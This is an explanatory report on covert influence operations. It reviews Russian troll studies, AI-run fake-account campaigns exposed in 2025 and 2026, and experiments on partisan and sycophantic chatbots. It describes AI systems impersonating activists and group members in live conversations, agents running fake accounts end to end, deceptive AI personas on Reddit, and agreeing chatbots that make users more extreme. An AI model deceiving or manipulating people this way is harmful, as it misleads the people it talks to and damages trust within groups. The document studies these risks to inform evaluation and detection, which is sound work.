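Eady and colleagues also found that a few people saw most of the agency's tweets. They estimate that 32 million American Twitter users may have had at least one in their timeline during the campaign, but 1% of the participants accounted for 70% of exposures, and 10% accounted for 98%. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many agency tweets in their timelines as Democrats or independents. In the last month before the election, the average participant's timeline contained about 4 agency tweets a day, alongside 106 from national news organisations and 35 from politicians.

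Neither study was an experiment. People who follow angry political accounts differ from those who don't, and comparing each person with their earlier self only partly corrects for those differences. Bail and colleagues point out that the best test would be to send similar messages to randomly chosen real users, which would be highly unethical.

There is some evidence on the other side. *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds* cites a working paper that found Twitter users changed the frequency and sentiment of their tweets after the agency's automated accounts contacted them. The working paper describes this as a correlation. The agency may have picked people who were already becoming more active, or the agency and the users may have been reacting to the same news.

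### Did the accounts only reach the convinced?

Bail and colleagues argue that the agency's accounts may have failed to polarize Americans because they mostly reached people who were already polarized. The users most likely to interact with the accounts were very interested in politics and followed mainly politicians and commentators from their own side. Such people rarely change their minds. Eady and colleagues make a similar argument about strong Republicans, who were going to vote for Trump anyway.

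This is a good argument against the idea that the agency won the election by converting voters on Twitter. It works less well for a persuader who poses as an ally, because that persuader is trying to reach people who already agree, for example to split their movement.

The surveys provide some evidence that the accounts did not make people more extreme. If the accounts had made many partisans much more hostile to the other party, Bail and colleagues' two measures of feelings might have picked it up. But neither study measured whether people had become more willing to accept violence or more certain of their views. Eady and colleagues measured polarization by how far apart people thought the two candidates stood, not by how much they disliked the other side.

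Neither study measured conflict inside a movement. The agency's accounts told feminists that their movement was too white, and its "Woke Blacks" account told followers that neither candidate deserved their vote. Finding out whether such posts worked would require a survey asking members how much they trusted their leaders and each other.

The surveys also covered the wrong people for this purpose. Strong Republicans saw most of the agency's tweets in Eady and colleagues' sample, so the results mainly describe that group and provide very little evidence about Black activists, even though the accounts posing as Black activists got the most reactions per tweet. Suppose a national sample of 1,500 includes 15 activists from one movement. If the false allies lowered all 15 activists' trust in their leaders by 20 points out of 100, the sample's average would fall by only 0.2 points, even though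 the loss of trust might be a serious problem for the movement.

A better argument for scepticism is that the agency's posts were a very small part of what most people saw. In Bail and colleagues' study, the agency accounted for about 0.1% of the likes, mentions and retweets by participants who had interacted with it. This argument applies to any aim a false ally might have, including sowing division, because most activists had plenty of real people to listen to. Real activists were already making many of the same points, sometimes more persuasively.

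Averages hide how heavily a few participants were exposed, though. The most exposed 1% of Eady and colleagues' sample is about 15 people. The study's figures imply that each of them had roughly 30,000 agency tweets in their timeline over the campaign, or more than 100 a day. That is about as many as the average participant had from all the national news organisations. We don't know how many of the tweets these people read, and 15 people are far too few to show what such heavy exposure does. But a group not much larger than that can be enough for a serious quarrel within a movement or a confrontation at a rally.

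The accounts may also have affected people who never read them. Eady and colleagues suggest that the campaign's largest effect may have been to convince Americans that it had succeeded, giving them a reason to distrust the election. Activists could dismiss a real member's complaint as coming from another Russian account, much as members of earlier movements accused each other of being informants.

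## Covert accounts run with AI in 2025 and 2026

The Internet Research Agency paid people to write posts for its fake activists. AI agents, which are models that can use software and carry out long tasks with little supervision, can now write such posts and open the accounts too. Companies and journalists exposed many covert operations that used AI in 2025 and 2026. They learned a lot about what the operators produced but very little about how it affected readers.

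### Agents that opened their own accounts

In September 2026, The New York Times reported that AI agents had run influence campaigns through thousands of fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok. US intelligence agencies and cybersecurity experts traced the campaigns to state-backed groups in China and Iran and to two private Israeli firms, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026). The agents used Chinese open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. US officials said this was one of the first times that agents based on such models had handled every stage of a campaign, from creating the accounts to coordinating their messages.

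One of the Israeli firms was IntelEye, which former employees of the spyware maker NSO Group founded in Tel Aviv. Before the Israeli election, it used the Chinese model DeepSeek to run about 1,000 fake accounts, which posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. Co-founder Maor Sellek said the firm "does not operate influence campaigns". He described the work as defensive research into how people could misuse models with weak safeguards, meant to help detect such misuse. He also said that only about 1,000 of the 10,000 accounts the firm bought had worked, and that the agents' comments hadn't been very successful.

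Posting for both sides fits this explanation, because a researcher would want to know whether the model would argue for either side. It also fits a firm preparing a product for clients of any party. In either case, the agents commented on live platforms, so real Israelis may have argued with them without knowing they were part of a test. Sellek's remark about poor results is weak evidence, since a firm accused of manipulating an election has good reason to play down its success.

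An account that praises Netanyahu isn't necessarily posing as one of his voters, either.

### Activists, students and nurses who didn't exist

Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (August 2026) describes covert networks that the company removed from Facebook and Instagram. All of them used generative AI, even if only for profile photos. The table shows four networks whose operators posed as members of the communities they addressed.

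| Origin | Assumed identities | What the accounts promoted | Followers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | American activists, students and graphic designers | Criticism of Republicans, and posts about immigration and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict | About 79,400 on Instagram |
| Iran | Researchers, nurses and women's rights advocates in African countries | Anti-Western messages, pro-Hamas activism and opposition to ties with Israel | About 12,800 on Facebook pages and 4,200 on Instagram |
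| Israel, probably for paying clients | Local activists, religious organisations and news outlets in several countries | Opposition to the governments of Iran and Angola, and hostility to Muslims and immigrants in France, the UK and Australia | About 32,500 on Facebook pages and 248,000 on Instagram |
| Russia | Armenians living abroad, such as "Ani, 25" from Berlin, and local media outlets | The Strong Armenia party, before the June 2026 election | About 9,600 on Facebook pages and 10,400 on Instagram |

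The Iranian network in Africa comes closest to the imagined newcomer in a protest group's chat, because its operators posted in real activists' Facebook groups. Meta reports no evidence of how the members responded. Follower counts don't show this either, because people follow accounts they already agree with and some followers may be fake. The Israeli network, for example, used clusters of automated accounts to post AI-written comments that made its main accounts look popular.

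Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report on nine influence operations, gives more detail about the conversations themselves. Anthropic linked one operation to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK), an exiled opposition group. The operators had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and copy his style. Claude then held live political conversations with the activist's contacts inside Iran, who, as far as Anthropic knows, did not know they were talking to an AI-assisted account. The operators also sent the same invented news headline to more than 30 contacts.

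The operation attacked both the Iranian government and the monarchists, who also oppose that government. It used the MEK's slogan, "Woman, Resistance, Freedom", instead of the slogan of the 2022 protests, "Woman, Life, Freedom". This looks like an attempt to pull the opposition towards the MEK and turn it against the monarchists.

Of all these cases, this is the clearest example of an AI posing as an ally in conversation. There is no evidence of whether the activist's contacts changed their minds. Even if there were, it wouldn't show how much a shared cause contributes, because the contacts presumably trusted him as a person they knew as well as a fellow opponent of the government. The operators also compiled profiles of people inside Iran that included their arrest histories, so persuasion wasn't the only danger to the contacts.

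In a much simpler case in Kenya, one person used Claude to write tweets in batches of 50, meant to look like spontaneous comments from ordinary Kenyans. The tweets praised the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices and claimed that the opposition coalition was falling apart before the 2027 election. The operator also used the same template to advertise shops.

Anthropic rated the Kenyan operation Category One, the lowest of six categories on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far content spreads. Content in this category stays within one community on one platform. Anthropic concluded that the tweets hadn't reached or influenced any real people.

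### Fake neighbours against data centres

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. Their operators seem to have worked for a private technology company with provincial government clients. They asked ChatGPT for comments, written as if by Americans from various backgrounds, complaining that AI data centres were raising ordinary families' electricity bills. OpenAI rated the activity Category One and found that most of the posts got little or no engagement.

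In August, X announced that it had found a network of about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts. Only about 200 of them had posted about data centres, according to TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm*. Those 200 amplified real Americans' worries about electricity prices and the power grid, and X acknowledged that the debate was legitimate. The company did not say who ran the accounts, how it had linked them to China, how many people they reached or what the rest of the network was doing.

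OpenAI's earlier finding gives X's claim some independent support, because it came from a different company's data and describes similar complaints, also with cartoons, on the same platform. But it doesn't show that X's 200 accounts belonged to the same operation, or that X was right about their origin. Both companies have an interest in the subject, since OpenAI depends on data centres and Elon Musk, who controls X, builds them. That is a good reason for X to let outside researchers examine the accounts, though it doesn't make either company's findings wrong.

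Even if X is right, 200 accounts can't explain much of the opposition to data centres. TechRadar points out that data support many of the concerns, but reports that Republicans asked the FBI to investigate the opposition as a Chinese psychological operation. A few impostors can give people a reason to dismiss everyone who makes the same complaint, as with the "outside agitators" of earlier protests.

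The operators whom OpenAI banned in June also tried to influence a real critic of the United States, a former Chinese police officer living there. They posed as Chinese immigrants, students, mothers and workers, and used ChatGPT to write messages encouraging him to talk about the failures of American policy. OpenAI considered this tactic new.

The false supporters wanted the officer to say more of what they already liked, so this was an attempt to extremise one person who could then influence many others. It resembles how the Internet Research Agency's accounts rewarded real activists with retweets. OpenAI doesn't report whether the officer changed what he said.

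### Journalists and institutes that didn't exist

Some of the most successful AI-assisted operations didn't pretend to belong to their audience. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian operation and an Iranian one that used invented experts and journalists as cover.

The Russians ran the Social Research Center, a supposed research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the centre recruited local people who apparently did honest research without knowing who they worked for. The operation mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region. Its operators used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents, among other things, but its human researchers seem to have produced much of the centre's published work.

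OpenAI rated this operation Category Five, the first it had disrupted at that level, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). But the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to an unknown superior, so the rating doesn't show that AI-written propaganda caused the operation's reach.

The Iranian operation used ChatGPT to edit articles and pitch them to editors. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* (2026) reports that real media outlets published nearly 100 of the articles under false names. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that the operation invented seven Western journalists. Getting past an editor is an achievement for a false persona, but it is a different task from winning the trust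 of a group's members.

A covert operation can use fake identities and still reach few people. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) covers the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. The operation's accounts included invented analysts with AI-generated photos and videos. According to Meta, its Facebook pages had about 200 followers in total, as did its Instagram accounts.

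People believe journalists and researchers because they expect them to know the facts and report them fairly, while they believe members of their own side partly because they expect them to share their goals. They may believe a local witness for both reasons, since the witness seems well informed and personally affected. In an operation that Anthropic linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates, the operator used Claude to write testimony about the war in Sudan for a UN meeting, so that material serving one side would seem to come from independent local witnesses.

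A persuader can also target its own side without creating a fake member of it. In Bangladesh, someone used Claude to produce at least 300 false news stories in support of the Awami League, a party that lost power in 2024. The stories accused the party's opponents of being foreign agents and were meant for its rural supporters, many of whom couldn't read well. Anthropic found no evidence that the party was involved. If the stories worked, they probably made supporters angrier at the other parties rather than winning new voters.

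### Accounts on both sides of a dispute

Like IntelEye, a user whose account Anthropic banned in June 2026 produced AI content that supported opposing sides. The user had Claude write posts for invented people meant to pass as members of groups for and against the Iranian government. Anthropic linked the account to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, which seems to be an Israeli-Singaporean surveillance vendor. A related part of the project included more than 255 synthetic accounts. Anthropic caught the work at a pilot stage and found no sign that anyone had used the accounts.

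The company may have wanted them for spying. Journalists had previously reported that S2T offered fake accounts for getting into private chat groups and collecting member lists. A persona with a history of suitable posts would look more trustworthy to a group's members, even if it never tried to change their opinions.

LKM Company, a French advertising agency, ran fake local newspapers and used Claude to rewrite the same news story with opposite political slants for different audiences. It published at least 8,913 articles on about 70 websites, and most got little engagement. Anthropic thinks the agency took whatever position its clients paid for.

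The operators in these cases may have wanted access, money or test results, and none of the evidence shows that they were trying to make a dispute worse by posing as both sides. The Internet Research Agency did try to do this when it called opposing groups to the same street in Houston. To distinguish between these motives, investigators would need to know whether the accounts for each side addressed the same people, and whether the operators cared how the two sides treated each other.

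An operation in Malaysia had more obvious potential to divide people because it focused on disagreements about race, religion and royalty. According to Anthropic, a Turkish technology company used Claude to build a platform that managed about 1,000 fake X accounts and targeted voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies. Anthropic found no evidence that the content had spread into real communities.

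### More output, uncertain influence

Renée DiResta, who studies online propaganda, writes in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026) that AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that it's still uncertain whether those campaigns change public opinion. *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025) found that AI made campaigns faster and larger. Researchers had expected it to make them more sophisticated as well.

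Producing more posts doesn't help much if nobody sees them. In Anthropic's cases, the operations with the widest real audiences distributed their material through state media. One operation, which reached Category Four, had its content broadcast every day by a radio station in the Central African Republic. Claude made the scripts easier to write, but the station already had listeners. A false ally in a group chat also has a ready audience, because the other members are there to read one another's messages.

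The operators' own figures can be even less reliable than follower counts. The Malaysian platform's dashboard counted millions of likes and views for one senior official, but the platform's fake accounts had generated them. Someone also requested a million artificial views for the prime minister's account. The Russians behind the Social Research Center reported their successes to a superior, so they had a reason to exaggerate, as did the FBI offices that claimed credit for fights among activists.

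The Breakout Scale avoids some of these problems, because it is based on evidence that content has spread beyond the operation's own accounts. But like a count of retweets, it measures reach, not changes in opinion or behaviour. It would place an AI that broke up a strike committee from inside one private chat in Category One, far below a video that a million people watched and forgot.

A low rating therefore gives some reassurance about mass propaganda but much less about small groups. A rating can also be low either because the AI failed to persuade its readers or because it had none. The Kenyan tweets failed for lack of readers, so they provide almost no evidence about whether they would have convinced a real member of a Kenyan party.

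### What these cases can teach evaluators

These cases suggest several realistic tests. One could measure whether a model can imitate a particular person well enough to talk to people who know them, as in the MEK case. Another could measure whether false supporters can get a real speaker to take a harder line. Tests could also include conversations that last for days. In one surveillance case, a user in China who knew no Arabic relied on Anthropic's model to write to people in Syria in the local dialect and translate their replies as they came in. The aim was to recruit sources with access to Uyghur fighters, not to change political opinions, but a persuader posing as an ally would need much the same skill.

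Writing 50 slogans at once is also a realistic task, but it is a much weaker test of persuasion because it mostly measures fluency, which current models already have. It is harder to keep the target's trust once the target starts asking questions.

People also did much of the work in these operations. The Kenyan operator chose the political messages before asking Claude for help, and the Russians in Latin America relied on human researchers. A test in which the model works alone could therefore underestimate what a person and a model can do together. To find out how much the model adds, evaluators would have to compare people who use it with equally skilled people who don't.

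As with police provocateurs, the known cases probably aren't typical. OpenAI and Anthropic can detect misuse of their own models, but they can't see what someone does with an open-source model on a private computer. The agents in the New York Times investigation used such models, and OpenAI has reported that China's strategy for covert online operations emphasises Chinese models run locally. Leaks sometimes reveal part of what the companies can't see. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) describes leaked internal documents from the Chinese company GoLaxy, which suggest that it was using AI to build influence operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong.

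Meta believes it can still catch AI-assisted networks by looking at how accounts behave, even when their posts look genuine. The networks it removed support this, but they can't show how many it missed.

Early detection also makes operations look weaker than they might have become. Anthropic often sees a campaign while its operators are still preparing it, and in several cases it banned them before they could build an audience. However, Anthropic chose to publish the most notable and novel cases of the misuse it catches, so typical attempts may be even weaker.

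Known cases could underrepresent skilful networks because those networks are harder to detect. Suppose there are 80 clumsy networks and 20 skilful ones, and investigators catch 60% of the clumsy ones but only 10% of the skilful ones. They would know about 48 clumsy networks and 2 skilful ones, so skilful networks would make up 4% of the known cases but 36% of the hidden ones (18 of 50). An evaluator who copied only the published cases would mostly be testing whether a model can do what the clumsy networks did.

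## Experiments in which AI speaks as a member of the target's group

The covert campaigns of 2025 and 2026 show that operators use AI to pose as an ally, but not how this affects the people it talks to. An ideal experiment would have an AI send some people a message as a fellow member of their own group, and send others the same message with no stated allegiance. It would measure whether the first group became more extreme or more divided than the second. No published trial seems to do all of this. Several do part of it, by varying how partisan an AI sounds, which party people think it favours, or which party it claims to speak for.

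### Writing in a party's voice

*Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (2025), another study led by Kobi Hackenburg, tested whether GPT-4 is more persuasive when it imitates the language and beliefs of a US political party ("partisan role-play"). Among 4,955 participants, the role-play messages were not significantly more persuasive overall than GPT-4's other messages. GPT-4 did about as well as human persuasion experts, and better on some issues, so weak writing probably doesn't explain the result.

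Posing as a party member means changing what readers believe about the author, which imitating the party's style may not do. A reader can recognise a paragraph as something a Democrat might write and still assume that it came from a campaign office or a machine. A researcher would have to ask readers who they thought the author was before concluding that impersonation had failed.

Opposite effects on the two parties' supporters may also cancel out in the overall figure. The experiment is good evidence that partisan phrasing alone doesn't make a message much more persuasive, but only weak evidence about the effect of falsely claiming to belong to the target's group.

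### A warning that the chatbot favours the other side

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, changed people's beliefs about the speaker instead. They had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they already held, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. The model had three turns to argue for the view of most academic economists.

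Before the conversation, participants saw one of four screens. The first was blank, and the second had a general warning that AI systems can be biased. The third had a warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the other party. The fourth added facts and a photograph linking Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, to that party. For example, Democrats read about his $1 million donation to Donald Trump's inaugural fund, while Republicans read about his donation towards re-electing Joe Biden.

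On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points after the blank screen but by only 0.86 after the strongest warning:

(1.20 − 0.86) ÷ 1.20 ≈ 28%

The 95% interval for this loss of persuasive effect is 16% to 40%. The shorter partisan warning reduced the effect by 23%, while the general warning made no detectable difference, so the partisan content seems to have mattered more than the reminder that AI can be biased. People who saw the strongest warning also wrote more and argued back more, so they hadn't simply stopped paying attention.

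The 28% is the persuasion lost when a roughly neutral speaker becomes a hostile one, since most people in the control group had no strong opinion about ChatGPT's politics. Nobody in the experiment read that ChatGPT favoured their own party, so the effect of a shared party wasn't tested. It might add much less than 28%, because people who already give a chatbot a fair hearing have little suspicion to overcome. Telling readers that ChatGPT leaned towards their own party might even make it less persuasive, since that is still a warning about bias.

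The result suggests that a persuader whom people would otherwise recognise as an opponent has a lot to gain by hiding its allegiance. People can also recognise an opponent without a label. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), researchers openly steered models towards liberal or conservative positions, and respondents moved less when the model argued for the other party's side. The argument itself may have revealed the model's allegiance, or respondents may just have found the argument less convincing.

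### A chatbot that claimed to belong to a party

*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial closest to this question. In September 2025, 1,983 Democrats and Republicans talked to a GPT-4.1 chatbot that presented itself as a supporter of one of the two parties. Each participant chose a political issue and described their position on it. The researchers then randomly assigned both the chatbot's party and whether it agreed with the participant, so a Democrat might talk to a chatbot posing as a fellow Democrat who disagreed with them, or as a Republican who agreed.

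The table shows how people's feelings differed, in points on a 100-point warmth scale, from those of participants who had talked to an agreeing chatbot from their own party. Affective polarization is the gap between warmth toward one's own party and warmth toward the other party. The two approximate figures are calculated from the published ones.

| Chatbot | Warmth towards own party | Warmth towards other party | Affective polarization |
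|---|---|---|---|
| Own party, disagreed | −2.3 | about +0.9 | −3.1 |
| Other party, agreed | −1.0 | +4.3 | −5.3 |
| Other party, disagreed | about −0.7 | +2.3 | −3.0 |

Kim and colleagues present the result in the first row as good news because affective polarization fell, but it fell mainly because people felt colder towards their own party. People also placed fellow supporters' views on the issue 5.4 points further from their own. Most of that gap (3.9 points) remained at least a month later, when nearly all the other effects had disappeared. These changes might suit a campaigner trying to reduce hostility between the parties, but they might also help an impostor trying to split one of them.

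The effect was small and appeared only among Democrats and only on non-economic issues. The chatbot disagreed politely, as a fellow supporter, and didn't try to turn anyone against their leaders, so the experiment doesn't show how much damage a more hostile impostor could do.

Changes in participants' own positions didn't differ detectably between conditions. An own-party chatbot that agreed with them didn't make them more extreme than one that disagreed, and a chatbot that disagreed didn't persuade them more when it spoke as a fellow supporter than when it spoke as an opponent. This is some evidence against a large effect of the party label on opinions. However, participants rated their agreement with a summary of a view they had just written, so most presumably started near the top of the scale, and a ceiling effect is likely.

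The researchers also asked about support for political violence and found no effect. Few answers exceeded 20 out of 100, so support had plenty of room to rise, but none of the chatbots was trying to raise it.

The trial has two other gaps. It didn't include a nonpartisan chatbot, so it can't show how much saying "I'm a Democrat too" adds when the participant is a Democrat. DiGiuseppe and Robison tested a neutral chatbot but not a friendly one. Kim and colleagues did the reverse, and the two teams measured different things. Participants also knew they were talking to an AI, so a chatbot that says it is a Republican may seem to them to be playing a part rather than to be one of them.

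An AI can affect how people feel about a group it represents even when they know it is an AI. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) reports that hostility fell in experiments where Democrats and Republicans talked to a chatbot representing the other party, in one case for ten minutes. An unpleasant chatbot could presumably damage a party's image among its opponents, though these experiments didn't test that.

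An own-party chatbot that disagreed may also have aroused suspicion. Participants' trust in AI fell about twice as much after they talked to it as after they talked to a disagreeing chatbot from the other party. Earlier research found that people usually tolerate criticism better from insiders than from outsiders, but participants were about equally dissatisfied with both chatbots. This doesn't contradict the earlier research, because the chatbot was disagreeing about a policy rather than criticising the party. It suggests that a supposed ally who takes an unexpected position has to explain why.

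### Agreeing chatbots

Kim and colleagues found no sign that agreement made people more extreme, but *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found that it did. Its three experiments covered 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. Brief conversations with chatbots that agreed with participants made the participants' attitudes more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that challenged them had the opposite effect.

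These chatbots made participants more extreme without falsely claiming to belong to their group. The researchers traced the effect mainly to the chatbots' choice of facts, all of which favoured the participant's side. Validation made the conversations more enjoyable but wasn't what made participants more extreme. A false ally might therefore do more to radicalise a group by steadily supplying one-sided facts than by telling its members they are right.

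Participants also saw the agreeing chatbots as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased. A persuader on the target's side may therefore avoid the suspicion that made ChatGPT less persuasive in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, even when the target knows it's an AI. It's still unknown how much a claim of membership would add, but it might add very little if agreement already makes the speaker seem fair.

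A chatbot can reinforce a person's beliefs without being told to. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), participants had to work out the rule behind sets of numbers. An ordinary chatbot raised their confidence by an average of 5.4 points. The researchers couldn't distinguish its effects from those of a chatbot they had told to supply evidence for the participant's current guess. The task wasn't political, which suggests that the problem isn't limited to subjects on which people want to be flattered.

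An AI can also make a conflict worse by agreeing with one side. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants recalled a real conflict with another person and discussed it for eight rounds with an AI that either took their side or didn't. Those whose actions the AI endorsed became less willing to repair the relationship. An AI posing as a fellow member could similarly deepen a rift between an activist and an organiser by sympathising with the activist, without ever criticising the organiser.

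*The AI's Poker Face* (2026) tested three versions of an AI in spoken conversations. One argued that something had gone "too far", another argued that it had "not gone far enough", and the third had no instruction to persuade. All three shifted opinions compared with a control group, and "not far enough" had particularly strong effects. One would expect that argument from someone trying to radicalise a movement. But it moved people who had initially disagreed with the AI more than those who had agreed, so much of its effect came from winning over opponents.

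### Does it matter whether the speaker seems human?

The evidence so far suggests that seeming human adds little persuasive power. Claude was as persuasive when it said it was an AI as when it posed as a Texan teacher named Nicole. According to its title, a 2025 paper by Esther Boissin and colleagues, cited by DiGiuseppe and Robison, found that conversations with AI reduce conspiracy beliefs even when people think the AI is human. In *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (Havin and Kleinman, 2025), 200 participants discussed controversial policies in Hebrew with either a person or a language model, and both groups changed their opinions by similar amounts.

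If humans and machines are about equally persuasive, merely labeling the speaker as an AI may not protect people much. A warning about what the AI is trying to do seems more promising. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that its intervention helped. In several studies, some participants saw a general warning before an AI tried to change their views. In one of these studies, another group also learned what the particular model was trying to achieve.

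That seems to conflict with DiGiuseppe and Robison's finding that a general warning had no effect. However, their warning was about accidental bias, and it recommended AI as a "helpful tool". People may react more strongly when they learn that a speaker wants to change their mind. If the persuader is posing as a group member, an AI label would also show that it had lied about belonging to the group. None of these experiments measured how people react to learning about that lie.

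### Secret accounts on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who didn't know they were in an experiment. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the researchers' accounts replied to 1,061 posts on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView. The draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?*, describes three ways of writing the replies. In the generic version, models received only the post. In the personalised version, they also received the poster's likely age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had inferred from the poster's Reddit history. In the third, a model trained on earlier successful replies imitated the forum's style. The table gives the share of replies that earned a delta, the forum's mark for a changed view.

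| Replies | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18% | 13–25% |
| AI, generic | 17% | 12–23% |
| AI, matched to the community's style | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human users | 3% | 2–3% |

The comparison with people somewhat favors the AI. For each post, the models wrote 16 possible replies and another model picked the winner in a knockout tournament, while the human figure averages over everyone who replied, including people who wrote a quick sentence. Among experienced users with many earlier deltas, the generic AI still ranked around the 96th percentile, so its success wasn't due only to weak competition. The researchers also had to drop more than half of the posts because users had deleted them, leaving 478. If people were more likely to delete posts after certain kinds of discussion, the rates could be too high or too low.

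Matching the community's style was the least successful approach. This fits the result for partisan role-play, but the style-matched replies came from a specially trained version of GPT-4o, and the other two kinds from a mixture of three models. The training may have weakened the arguments as well as making the tone more familiar. The people on r/ChangeMyView also have no shared cause, so sounding like a regular there is a weak form of in-group membership.

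Some accounts made much stronger claims about who they were. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes one that wrote against the Black Lives Matter movement "as a Black man" and another that claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. The first resembles impostors who attack a movement while posing as members of the group it represents.

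The experiment can't show whether these identity claims helped, because the researchers didn't randomise them. A model may have invented a relevant identity mainly on posts where personal experience would matter, and those posts may have been easier or harder to answer anyway. The overall result also doesn't show whether the poster belonged to the group the model claimed to belong to. Since the forum requires direct replies to challenge the poster, the accounts had little chance to push people further in the direction they already leaned.

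According to the draft, no user suggested that an AI might have written the comments. But Reddit had already removed some of the accounts for breaking its rules, so the company may have noticed something the users didn't.

### Objections and the decision not to publish

The forum's moderators told users about the experiment in April 2025, after learning of it from the researchers. AI Incident Database's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (2025) reproduces their post. The moderators objected that users had come to talk to people and hadn't agreed to take part in research, that the forum banned undisclosed AI, and that one account had pretended to be a rape victim. They also said the ethics committee had approved values-based arguments, but the researchers had switched to personalised ones without consulting it again. They pointed out that OpenAI had been able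 to study persuasion using a downloaded copy of the forum.

Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the Reddit experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sara Gilbert of Cornell University worried that the forum might no longer work if its users couldn't trust that they were talking to people. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes the instructions given to the model that profiled users, which falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

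The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rules but defended the study. They argued that people on r/ChangeMyView ask for arguments against their own views, that disclosing the use of AI would have made the experiment impossible, and that the subject was important enough to justify the study. They had checked every comment for harmful content before posting it.

Their first argument justifies sending people counterarguments but not false biographies, because someone who asks to hear the other side hasn't asked for invented testimony about rape. The argument from importance is stronger, because paid participants who know they are in a study may behave differently from people on a real forum. But the researchers didn't randomise the claimed identities, so they learned the least from the most objectionable part of the deception.

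The project was submitted to the ethics committee as research on whether AI could reduce polarization, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. The committee called this part of the project "exceptionally challenging". It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. The lead researcher later received a formal warning. The university at first thought suppressing the results would be disproportionate, given their importance and what it saw as minimal risks. After the public criticism, the researchers decided not to publish, and Reddit announced that it would make formal legal demands.

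### AI members of human groups

A false ally in a group chat has to influence people who also influence each other. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026; not the Chen and colleagues who tested Claude as Nicole) put AI agents into groups of 24. In each of 40 rounds, members were paired at random, described the same abstract shape and then saw their partner's description. The human members didn't know which partners were AI. The researchers measured consensus by how similar the final descriptions were.

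| AI agents | Humans | Consensus compared with an all-human group |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21 | +8% |
| 8 | 16 | −23% |
| 12 | 12 | −15% |
| 18 | 6 | +4% |

When there were only a few agents, they mostly adapted to the humans and helped the group agree. When agents made up a third or half of the group, neither side fully adapted to the other, and the group agreed less. At three-quarters, the humans adopted the agents' way of describing the shape but were less happy with the result.

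The figures for the middle of the table are relevant to divisive influence because an operator who wanted to stop a group from agreeing wouldn't need a majority. But the experiment had only 127 human participants, exactly enough for one group in each setting (the all-human group and three variations). A single stubborn or unusually cooperative group could have produced any one of these differences. Confirming the pattern would require many groups of each kind.

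One variation suggests something about how an infiltrator might behave. When the researchers told the eight agents to stick to their own descriptions, consensus fell by about another 10%, but the agents had more influence over the ideas in the final descriptions. Telling them to adopt their partners' wording reduced that influence. Chen, Liu and colleagues conclude that agents gain most by adapting early and resisting change later.

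After the game, participants reviewed some of their exchanges and guessed whether each partner had been human. In groups where agents were at most half the members, people were less willing to adopt descriptions that they later guessed an AI had written. They may have been resisting influence from machines, or they may have disliked certain descriptions and therefore guessed that a machine had written them. The preference was reversed in the group with 18 agents, but that group included only six people.

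The experiment can't show whether AI members could change a movement's demands, because people rarely have strong feelings about how to describe an abstract shape. *Understanding Online Polarization Through Human-Agent Interaction in a Synthetic LLM-Based Social Network* (Donkers and Ziegler, 2025) used a political subject, universal basic income. Each of the 122 participants spent ten minutes on an imitation of X where the only other users were 30 AIs. In some versions of the site the AI users were extreme and confrontational, and in others they were moderate and admitted doubts.

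Opinions about basic income didn't shift significantly more on the confrontational site. Each of the six versions had about 20 participants, so the researchers could easily have missed a modest effect. They chose basic income because few people hold firm opinions about it, which makes their participants unlike the members of a committed movement.

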